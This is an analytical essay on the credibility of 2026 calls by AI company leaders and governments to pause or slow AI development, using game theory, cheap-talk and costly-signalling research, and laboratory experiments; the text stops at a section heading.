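# The credibility of calls by AI developers and governments to pause or slow AI

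## What is being asked for, and why is it hard to believe?

In September 2026 the heads of rival artificial intelligence (AI) companies publicly called for AI development to slow down. Their companies compete to train more capable AI systems, known as models. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, had said they agreed.

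The companies' conduct since September is mixed evidence for the credibility of their calls to slow AI. They have kept building it, and in early November one group said that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic have also each delayed some training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

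The calls for a slowdown met immediate suspicion. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, they were either seeking regulation to protect themselves from competitors or manoeuvring for the election season. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips to China, as *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) noted, and Beijing dismissed his whole plan.

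A statement or pledge is credible when a well-informed rival has good reason to believe it. The developers and governments calling for a pause or slowdown in 2026 do not all want the same thing, so judging their calls by this standard first requires knowing what each of them wants.

### Four different demands

Restraint, the broadest term, means choosing to develop AI more slowly than one could, or not at all for a time. A pause is a temporary stop to some defined kind of development, such as training more capable models. Pacing slows the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two AI firms and puts both pausing and pacing on one scale of speed, where zero is a pause and one is racing at full speed. In the model, two firms pacing side by side advance exactly as fast as safety research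 and institutions do. A ban forbids a kind of system, either permanently or until some condition is met. A promise about what the owner will do with AI once it exists is a separate category, because it doesn't limit the speed of development.

Public calls have covered all of these:

- Pause: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked in 2023 for six months without training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, recount.
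- Pause, if others join: Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option of a pause or slowdown, with companies in several countries stopping together under rules they could check, according to *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*.
- Pacing, through an international body: OpenAI asked the same month for an organisation able to slow development when needed, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.
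- Tools for pacing: 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop them.
- Pacing: Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, in September.
- Ban: the Future of Life Institute again, in October 2025, on superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it.
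- Pause and ban together: the US senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to make the most advanced AI illegal.
- Promise about use: Amodei, who proposes that governments agree not to use AI for a few plainly dangerous purposes, such as producing biological weapons.

Some executives oppose calls to pause or slow AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia think each company should set its own pace, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026).

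A pledge to pace AI development is harder to check than a pledge to pause it. A developer breaks a pause the moment it starts a forbidden training run, but there is no comparable test for pacing until someone sets a baseline. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Only the developer is in a position to know how fast it otherwise could have gone, so a company that doubles its speed can say, perhaps truthfully, that it would have tripled it.

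Promises to limit how AI is used are easier to obtain than promises to slow its development, but they are weaker evidence of restraint. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports how Amodei ranks possible agreements between governments. He thinks a ban on narrow dangerous uses is the most feasible, followed by joint testing of models before release, and then a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems build better AI systems. A government could fully comply with the ban while training stronger models at full speed, so its compliance would not be evidence that it was slowing down.

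### The race as a game

In TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, John Strand, who owns a security firm, says that slowing down works only for someone who believes the other side will slow down too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes this claim precise.

Two rivals each choose whether to hold back or race. A sincere caller prefers mutual restraint to racing while its rival holds back. An opportunist would most like to race while its rival holds back. The table gives each outcome a value, and only one of these values differs between the two kinds of actor.

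| The caller | The rival | Value to a sincere caller | Value to an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| restrains | restrains | 4 | 4 |
| races | restrains | 3 | 5 |
| races | races | 2 | 2 |
| restrains | races | 0 | 0 |

If its rival restrains itself, an opportunist gets 5 by racing instead of 4; if its rival races, it gets 2 by racing instead of 0. Racing is better either way, so nothing the opportunist learns about its rival's plans can change its choice. Two opportunists therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both restrained themselves.

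A sincere caller has to estimate the chance that its rival will restrain itself. Let *p* be that estimate. Restraint is then worth 4 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is 4*p*. Racing is worth 3 × *p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 2/3, or odds of at least two to one. The threshold is above one half because the caller loses 2 points by trusting a rival who races (0 instead of 2), but only 1 by racing against a rival who would have held back (3 instead of 4).

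Two parties that sincerely call for restraint are playing a stag hunt, a game named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The game has two stable outcomes, in which neither player gains by changing course alone. In one, both hold back and each gets a payoff of 4. In the other, both race and each gets 2.

Small doubts are enough to produce the bad outcome. An opportunist always races, so a sincere caller who sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is an opportunist will race whatever else it believes. If the chance is only one in five, the caller must still be at least five-sixths sure that a sincere rival would hold back, because the overall chance that the rival holds back must reach two-thirds (4/5 × 5/6 = 2/3). A sincere rival makes the same calculation about the caller, so each also has reason to worry about the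 other's doubts.

Rivals who sincerely want to slow down but distrust each other race just as opportunists do, so racing alone does not prove bad faith. Anthropic's faster development in 2026 is equally consistent with opportunism and with wanting to slow down but not trusting the others to follow. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* described the problem sincere developers face when they wrote that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

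A call for restraint is hard to believe because an opportunist gains more from being believed than a sincere caller does. On the same numbers, a caller that persuades its rival to hold back moves from 2 to 4 if it is sincere and from 2 to 5 if it is an opportunist.

Researchers disagree about whether AI developers and governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows that the usual case for racing presupposes a prisoner's dilemma, then disputes that premise by arguing that racing raises the risks to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a government that understood its own interests would have the same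 preferences as one that sincerely called for a pause or slowdown, even without any special goodwill.

### What the numbers leave out

The values in the table are illustrative. Only their order determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but the threshold of 2/3 also depends on their size. If racing against a restrained rival were worth 1 to a sincere caller instead of 3, the threshold would fall to a 40 percent chance of the rival's restraint.

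The table's most important omission is the danger that AI may pose to everyone, including whoever wins. Roussel and colleagues put this danger at the centre of their model of two states that can either race toward superintelligence or pause. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, and they measure the harm from that catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas yield a stag hunt when the harm is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times that value. In a stag hunt, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Below that range both states race, and above it each pauses even if the other does not. In practice, leaders act on the harm they expect, so a call for restraint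 may be partly an attempt to raise their estimate of it.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division for firms that care only about profit and would lose it in a disaster. Only racing is stable when risk is low, only pacing is stable when risk is high, and both are stable in between. Fear can therefore make a purely selfish firm hold back, so a rival trying to predict its behaviour should consider how dangerous the firm thinks AI is before considering how decent its managers are. In this model, faster progress in safety research favours pacing, but both firms may still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as they can.

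Repeated choices let firms punish a breach, which a single choice does not. Each firm can pace today because it expects the others to respond to a breach by racing tomorrow. The threat works only if the others find out about the breach. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Risk can also accumulate over repeated rounds. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose the unsafe option do better in every round than two who both play safe. Playing safe together does better over the whole race only when the risk accumulated through unsafe play can exceed about 13 percent. A developer who looks one product cycle ahead and one who looks at the whole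 race may therefore read the same facts and honestly disagree about whether there is any reason to slow down.

Real rivals are also unequal. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state far enough ahead may pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway, while the state behind sees the pause as its one chance to overtake and races. Karpf's complaint about Amodei has some force here, because a slowdown that applies equally to everyone keeps the leader in first place. But a laggard can race without betraying the leader. In the pacing arrangement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm behind goes at full speed until it catches up, and the leader waits once it is far enough ahead of safety.

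Finally, there are more than two actors. Several American companies compete with one another and with Chinese developers, under governments that have their own aims. Roussel and colleagues expect that with more players, a moratorium would be stable under fewer conditions. The table suggests why, if one racer is enough to undo the benefit of everyone else's restraint. When four rivals each have an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is about 66 percent, just short of the threshold.

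### Three questions about a caller

People who argue over whether Amodei or Altman "means it" are often arguing about different things.

One question is whether the caller is sincere now. In the table, this is whether the caller values racing against a restrained rival at 3 or at 5. Most of the suspicion in September was about this, but Karpf maintains his objection even assuming that Amodei's concern is genuine.

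Another question is whether the caller will still support a pause or slowdown later, when circumstances may have changed. A company that sells shares gains owners who never made the promise, and an election can replace the government that made it. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead shrinks, his proposal allows less slowing, even if his views stay the same.

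Callers may also be unable to carry out the pause or slowdown they ask for. A chief executive can postpone a training run at his own company but not at a competitor's. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, whereas Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before it addresses safety. The two statements are compatible, since one company can act alone where several cannot lawfully agree, but a promise to act alone covers only the company that makes it.

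It is easy to mistake evidence on one of these points for evidence on another. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of its employees. These evaluators could establish that Anthropic is keeping its safety commitments this month, but not what its shareholders will want in a year or whether Google will slow down too.

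## When can words alone be believed?

A developer can publish an essay calling for a slowdown and continue training its models. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody and nobody can check it. Public calls for a slowdown rarely fit this definition completely, since a chief executive who goes back on one may lose face, but the pure case shows how credible words can be with nothing to back them up.

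Words alone can be believed when a lie would hurt the speaker as well as the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an employer with two vacancies, one suited to an able worker and the other to a less able one, and an applicant who would be unhappy in the wrong job. She tells the truth about her ability, and the employer believes her because a lie would hurt her too. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she would claim to be able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

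Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between, where the two sides' interests partly agree. A speaker knows some quantity, a listener acts on what it hears, and the speaker wants the listener to believe the quantity is somewhat higher than it is. Exact figures cannot be credible, because a listener who knew the size of the exaggeration would subtract it, and the speaker would then add it back. Vague statements can be credible, because the only exaggeration available may be larger than the speaker wants.

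Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its newest model is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The government thinks every value equally likely, and the developer would like the government's estimate to be 0.1 too high. The developer can then credibly say "low" for dangers up to 0.3 and "high" for anything above. The government responds by estimating the danger at the midpoint of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer whose model's danger is 0.2 would like the government to think 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it honestly says "low". If the developer wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, no such dividing line would exist and the government would learn nothing from its words. In general, talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

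There is also always an outcome in which talk has no effect. If the listener ignores every word, the speaker has no reason to choose words with care, and the listener is then right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They think people start from a sentence's plain meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A government that dismisses every foreign call for restraint is being consistent, but it may be missing information.

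### Aumann's objection

A call for restraint usually includes a statement about the caller's own plans, which the caller can still change. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out if the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In the payoff example, an opportunist who says "I will restrain" fails both tests, since it would race anyway (for 5 instead of 4) and gains from being believed (5 instead of 2). A sincere caller passes the first test, since it gets 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. But it fails the second, because if it lost confidence in its rival and decided to race, it would get 3 if the rival held back and 2 if the rival raced. It would therefore want the rival to believe "I will restrain" even when the statement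 was false.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990, using a stag hunt with the same order of payoffs. Each player gains if the other cooperates, so each promises to cooperate, and their agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do". On this argument, even two developers that both preferred mutual restraint, and knew this about each other, would have no reason to be reassured by each other's promises.

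The conclusion would reverse if racing against a restrained rival were worth less to the caller than racing against a rival that also races, which means the 3 must fall below 2. A caller that planned to race would then want its rival to race too, and would have no reason to promise restraint. Fear of a common catastrophe is unlikely to change the payoffs in this way, because a second racer normally adds to the danger, but a penalty for racing against a rival that had held back could. A sincere caller's promise would pass both tests if the penalty were more than 1 point. An opportunist would keep its promise only if the penalty were above 1, and would stop wanting a rival to believe a false promise only if it were above 3. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about firms that invite each other to collude. The invitation becomes self-signalling if a firm that cheats ends up sufficiently worse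 off than if the firms had never begun to cooperate.

They accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still do a good deal to bring the hunters together. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's reasoning is compelling if a player decides what to do before deciding what to say, but much less clear if the player speaks first and then decides what to do.

### What players did in the laboratory

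In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (1997), Clark, Kay and Sefton tested the objection with 160 people at the University of Manchester. Each person played ten rounds for money, against a different opponent every time. In half the sessions, both players first announced at the same time what they intended to choose, but neither had to follow through. If both cooperated, each got 1,000 points, and a player who cooperated alone got nothing. The games differed only in the payoff from the safe choice. Game II has Aumann's structure. Game III, which the experimenters added in two further sessions, has the reversed payoffs, under which players should announce their intentions honestly.

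| Game | Safe choice against a cooperator | Safe choice against another safe player | Agreements to cooperate that both players kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 800 | 800 | 137 of 148 (93%) |
| II | 900 | 700 | 32 of 130 (25%) |
| III | 700 | 900 | 18 of 25 (72%) |

Players promised to cooperate about equally often in the first two games, in 86 and 81 percent of announcements, but the games differed in how often players meant it. Talk raised mutual cooperation from 2 to 70 percent of rounds in Game I, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 percent in Aumann's game.

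Game III suggests that rivals who can believe each other may still agree to race. Only about half of the announcements in that game promised cooperation. Many players used the chance to talk to settle on not cooperating, which was safe and paid almost as much, and they kept 21 of their 22 agreements to do so.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, found a much more hopeful result with 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote down an intended choice, the other read it, and then both chose. All three versions of the stag hunt had Aumann's structure. In the mildest, a player had to be two-thirds sure that the other would cooperate for cooperating to be the better choice, the same threshold as in the payoff example. Both players cooperated in 86 percent of rounds, compared with 16 percent without messages.

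When the sender had to choose before writing the message, mutual cooperation fell to 38 percent. Behaviour also became erratic. Of six groups, two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped cooperating, and two remained mixed. These results give some support to Farrell's suggestion about the order of events. A developer that buys its chips and schedules its training runs before calling for restraint is closer to a sender who chooses first and writes afterwards.

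Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which senders promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time and kept about one promise in ten. Receivers were not fooled, and cooperated about as rarely. But some people hesitate to lie even when lying would benefit them. In the experiment behind *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap*, about half of the players inclined to defect did not imitate the cooperators' messages.

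The Manchester and Barcelona results are hard to reconcile. Payoffs do not explain the gap, because Charness reran Game II in Barcelona with one-way written messages and got mutual cooperation in 84 percent of rounds. Two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, a handwritten promise may carry more weight than a keystroke, or the two groups of students may have expected different things of each other. The first explanation has some theoretical support. Ellingsen and Östling find in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that in simple symmetric games one-way talk never makes coordination less likely, whereas adding a second speaker raises payoffs in some games and lowers them in others.

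For AI, the safest reading is that Aumann was wrong to say such promises convey nothing, but right that they are fragile. Unlike developers and governments, the students played for about ten dollars or less and knew each other's payoffs exactly.

### Talk between rivals who may be opportunists

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two rival states that are unsure of each other's aims and decide at the same moment whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, each gets 0. A state that builds bears a cost *c*, which can be moral or political as well as financial, and gains a small advantage *μ* if the other holds back. A state that holds back while the other builds loses *d*, which is larger than any possible cost of building. Each state knows its own cost but not its rival's, and the two costs are independent.

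A state whose cost *c* is below *μ* is an opportunist: it builds regardless of what its rival does. Every other state would prefer that nobody built, but will build if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do so. If *p* is the chance that the rival builds, a state builds when *c* is at most (1 − *p*) × *μ* + *p* × *d*.

A few opportunists can be enough to make every state build. If *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.4 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8, only 5 percent of states are opportunists. But a 5 percent risk of facing one is enough to make every state with a cost up to 0.88 build, which is 11 percent of them. The higher risk makes more states build, and the share climbs through 18, 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent until every state builds, although 95 percent of them wanted mutual restraint.

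Baliga and Sjöström prove that this must happen, no matter how rare opportunists are, if for every possible cost *c*, the share of states with a cost of *c* or less, multiplied by *d*, is at least *c*. The spiral stops if states with low costs are scarce enough. It also stops if everybody knows one side's true cost and that cost is not too low, because the spiral requires distrust on both sides. In the simpler payoff example, a 5 percent chance of meeting an opportunist would not have ruled out trust. The difference comes from the states in the middle, which are not opportunists but are easily frightened.

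Now suppose both states announce, before they decide, whether they are doves or hawks. An arrangement in which the tough states say "hawk" and the rest say "dove" cannot prevent the race, because the toughest states do better by posing as doves. A less obvious arrangement can prevent it.

| Kind of state | Cost of building | Announcement | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Dove | Builds |
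| Fairly tough | Somewhat higher | Hawk | Holds back only if the other also said "hawk" |
| Normal | All higher costs | Dove | Holds back only if the other also said "dove" |

Normal and very tough states both want to minimize the chance that the rival builds, so they say "dove". Fairly tough states care most about not being caught unprepared if the rival builds, so they say "hawk". This provokes more building, but they then know exactly what the rival will do and can match it. Their honesty also helps the other states. Fear of the very tough states would otherwise spread to the normal states through the fairly tough ones. Once the fairly tough states have identified themselves, they are no longer among those saying "dove", and two normal states can trust each other's word.

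As opportunists become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls towards zero, but they have to be very rare for it to get close. With the illustrative numbers above, the model gives mutual restraint in about 44 percent of meetings, compared with none if the states cannot talk. This rises to about 65 percent if *μ* is smaller, so that only 1 percent of states are opportunists, and to 86 percent if only one state in a thousand is.

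In this model, talk does not reveal which states are opportunists. Baliga and Sjöström show that in any outcome better than a guaranteed arms race, opportunists sometimes arm against a peaceful rival that trusted them. The most and least trustworthy states both call for restraint, while those in between do not. If AI developers behaved the same way, an executive who publicly rejected a slowdown might be a better partner in one than some who called for it.

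The result also fails if moving first brings a large advantage, because the states are then in a prisoner's dilemma and no announcement can help. This is the most serious obstacle to applying the result to AI, since people who expect the first superintelligence to decide everything are describing such an advantage. The model also assumes two unified actors and a single decision, whereas an AI company answers to investors and a government and decides again with every new model.

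Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested a simplified version on 160 people in Birmingham, who could send each other free-form messages. Talk reduced aggressive choices, as the theory predicts. But without talk, the condition that was supposed to make everyone choose aggression had no statistically detectable effect. People may be less prone to the spiral than the theory predicts, in which case there is less aggression for talk to prevent.

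### Who gains from being believed

The listener's natural question, why the speaker would want anyone to believe this, has different answers for different callers.

The leader in an AI race gains from a freeze even if AI is harmless, so its call for one is weak evidence of danger. But the same interest makes its promise to take part in a freeze more believable, since it has less to gain by restarting a race it was already winning. A self-interested offer can also be sincere. In 1913, Winston Churchill proposed that Britain and Germany take a "naval holiday", which Germany turned down. Britain had the larger fleet, but Baliga and Sjöström still class his offer as sincere.

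A party that is behind can use a treaty as cover while it catches up. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. Hitler did not intend to respect the limit, and in 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, boasted that the western powers had "let us slip through the risky zone".

The terms of a proposal can help separate these motives from concern about danger. A leader that wanted only to keep its lead would resist Fudenberg and Koh's pacing arrangement, which lets the firm behind catch up first. A laggard that wanted only time would resist stopping at the same moment as the leader. A caller that agrees to such terms in principle is still only talking, but it stands to gain less from the proposal.

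An established firm may want regulation more than it wants to slow down. Licences and audits cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new competitor, so it can profit from exaggerating the danger even if it obeys every rule itself. Established firms may also profit from slowing down together. Farrell and Rabin describe a producer proposing to a rival that both cut output. Each wants the other to agree whether or not it intends to comply, so the proposal is not self-signalling, but antitrust law discourages such conversations because they may work anyway. A joint AI slowdown could likewise save the companies a lot of money on computing, so their saying it is for safety would not show whether safety or profit was the motive.

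A statement against the speaker's interest carries more weight than one that serves it. A warning is informative to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the next generation of models is seriously dangerous. A company that would profit from strict rules might warn of danger 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not, so its warning raises the listener's estimate only to 27 percent. A company that would lose by the rules might warn 50 percent of the time if the danger were real and 5 percent if it were not, so its warning raises the estimate to 71 percent. By this reasoning, a call for a slowdown from Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, would tell a listener more than the same call from Amodei.

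In the earlier example of the developer that exaggerates by 0.1, a report of "low" narrows the danger to less than a third of the scale, while "high" leaves more than two-thirds of it open. So a company with a reason to play up the danger is more informative when it reports that a model is safe, provided that saying so really is against its interest. This is often hard to establish, because a slowdown may reduce a company's sales this year but protect it from competitors for the next ten.

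Listeners may not adjust for a speaker's incentives in practice. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017) had a third party with a stake in the outcome send a public message to two players in conflict. An aggressive message made the players more aggressive and a conciliatory one made them less so, and the third party's incentives made little difference to how they responded.

The opposite mistake is to treat a suspect motive as proof that a warning is false. In the numerical example, even the self-interested warning raised the estimate of danger from 20 to 27 percent. A motive to exaggerate can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if the company were more likely to give it when there was no danger. A suspect motive is a stronger reason to doubt a pledge, because keeping a pledge depends on what the speaker later chooses to do. Whether a model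 is dangerous does not depend on who gives the warning, so outsiders who test Anthropic's models will get the same results whether Amodei wants safety or market share.

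## Which costs tell a sincere caller from a bluffer?

A rival can judge a pledge to slow down by looking at what the caller gave up to make it and would lose by breaking it. A costly signal is a statement or act that makes the sender lose something, now or later, and may therefore reveal the sender's intentions. But many losses reveal nothing, and some that make a threat believable do little to make a promise of restraint believable.

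### What a cost has to do

A signal separates the sincere from bluffers only if the sincere alone find it worth sending. The economist Michael Spence set out this condition in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using education as his example. Even if a degree teaches nothing useful, employers can treat it as proof of ability if able people find it easier to get and the higher wage is worth the effort only for them.

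A signal can lose its value when it becomes easy for everyone to send. On Freelancer.com, where people apply for short jobs, an application tailored to the job used to be a sign of quality because it took effort to write. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) study how language models have disrupted this signal by writing the applications.

In the payoff example, making the signal expensive would not help either, because no price would attract only the sincere caller. Being believed is worth 2 points to a sincere caller and 3 to an opportunist. If both could buy belief by burning the same amount of money, both would pay any price below 2, only the opportunist would pay between 2 and 3, and neither would pay more than 3.

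Burning money works better as a signal for threats than for calls for restraint. A state that threatens war over a territory wants to look as if it cares a lot about the territory, and a state that does care will pay more to get its way. But a caller for restraint wants to look like the kind of actor that gains less from its rival's trust, and that kind of actor will pay less. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same problem with an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Both a peaceful and an aggressive United States would want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would gain more from avoiding it, so it would match whatever the peaceful one spent.

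A cost can still separate sincere callers from opportunists if it is higher for the opportunists. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give military examples, such as cutting arms spending or investing in mainly defensive technology, which cost an expansionist state more than a peaceful one. An AI developer might do the equivalent by cancelling an order for chips. Suppose this costs a developer 1 point if it means to slow down and 4 if it means to race. The sincere developer will accept a cost of 1 to gain 2, but the opportunist will not accept a cost of 4 to gain 3. The difference in cost shrinks if the sincere developer fears that it will have to race after all, since it would then need the chips just as much.

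A signal can also be useful even if some opportunists copy it. Suppose half of all callers are sincere and all of the sincere ones send the signal. If at most half of the opportunists copy it, then out of 100 callers, 50 sincere ones and no more than 25 opportunists send it. At least two-thirds of the senders are then sincere, which is enough for a sincere rival to hold back if it expects sincere callers to keep their word. If the rival thinks only one caller in five is sincere, the signal must be one that at most one opportunist in eight copies for the rival to believe that two-thirds of the senders are sincere.

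Some opportunists may well fail to copy a signal that others can send. A three-month delay would hurt a developer just behind its rival much more than a developer with a year's lead. Other opportunists may be reluctant to lie, like many of the would-be defectors in *Cheap Talk is Not Cheap*.

A penalty for racing changes an opportunist's behavior without revealing that it is an opportunist. Suppose a caller loses 2 points if it races against a rival that has held back. The opportunist's payoff for doing so falls from 5 to 3. It now has the same payoffs as a sincere caller, and will hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will.

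But the opportunist would sign a pledge whether the penalty for breaking it was small or large. If the penalty is 2 points, it signs, complies and gets a payoff of 4. If the penalty is half a point, it signs, races and gets 4.5. Either is better than the 2 it gets when nobody believes it. A rival should therefore judge the pledge by the size of the penalty and the chance that someone will impose it. Willingness to sign is weak evidence of sincerity, and an opportunist that has complied for years will race once the penalty lapses.

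### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their words credible. They can sink costs, by spending money on, for example, mobilizing troops, or tie their hands, by ensuring that they would suffer for breaking a commitment later. In the paper's model of a crisis, leaders never bluff by sending either signal and then backing down when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

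Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in timing and in whether the costs depend on the leader's later actions. Sunk costs come early, regardless of what the leader does next, while the costs of tied hands come later and fall only on a leader who breaks the commitment. The other two combinations are installment costs, which come later whatever the leader does, and reducible costs, which come early but which the leader can partly or fully recover by following through.

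The examples in this table come from *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that applies the four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the caller pays | Effect of keeping its word | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Building facilities to test and evaluate AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public commitment to test models |
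| Installment | Later | None | Keeping account of the chips used in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Recovers some or all of it | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The money spent building it is a sunk cost, and the money and risk of running it are installment costs.

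Reducible costs may explain why some gestures that took little sacrifice have been persuasive. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. This made a war less harmful to the United States, though no easier to win, and so made the threat of one more believable. Soviet intelligence also reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties. Quek notes that this report was among the last Nikita Khrushchev received before he wrote to propose a settlement.

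An upfront cost that can be recovered later supports a promise of restraint only if the caller has to hold back to recover it. CSET's example of interpretable models does not meet this condition by itself, because a developer benefits from understanding its models better whether it slows down or races. Test facilities also benefit a developer either way. They may show that a company cares about safety, but that company could still want to be first.

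A deposit would work better than a penalty. Suppose a developer hands a third party assets worth 2 points and gets them back only if it does not race against a rival that holds back. Its incentives are the same as under a penalty of 2, but nobody has to collect the money afterwards. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals for the commitment they study, which is about use. They suggest deposits of this kind, though they admit that governments have hardly any experience of using them to show peaceful intentions.

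Installments have a different weakness, because a caller that has promised to pay every year may stop. Quek points out that the caller may therefore need to tie its hands to make the future payments believable. Sunk costs do not have this problem, because the money has already been spent. But if a developer pays for outside inspection every year, its rivals at least get a warning if it stops.

### How observers reacted to each cost

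Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the reducible version, X got the full amount back if it went to war. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 for very unlikely to 6 for very likely. The table gives the average ratings.

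| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Low costs made the threat more credible only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, the average rating was slightly lower with a low cost than with none, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal could count against its sender by revealing an unwillingness to send a stronger one. High sunk costs and tightly tied hands raised credibility. High installment costs had no statistically clear advantage over a threat with no cost, and Quek suspects that people discount future costs.

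The results are better evidence about the size of a cost than about which kind is best. The four no-cost versions all described a threat that was free to make, but their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is almost three times the effect of a high tied-hands cost, which raised the rating by 0.46, so the wording alone evidently influenced people a good deal. The description of reducible costs may also have raised their rating by spelling out what X would get back by keeping its word.

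The participants were onlookers with nothing at stake, and they were judging a threat. In an earlier set of experiments, Quek had people play a signalling game with real incentives. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, so the payment was informative, but opponents backed down equally often whether or not the player had paid. A developer could likewise make a real sacrifice to show that it wanted to slow down, and its rivals might not respond. Experience may not change this, since Quek cites a study in which a highly elite group responded to costly signals much as a national sample did.

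### Reassurance by steps

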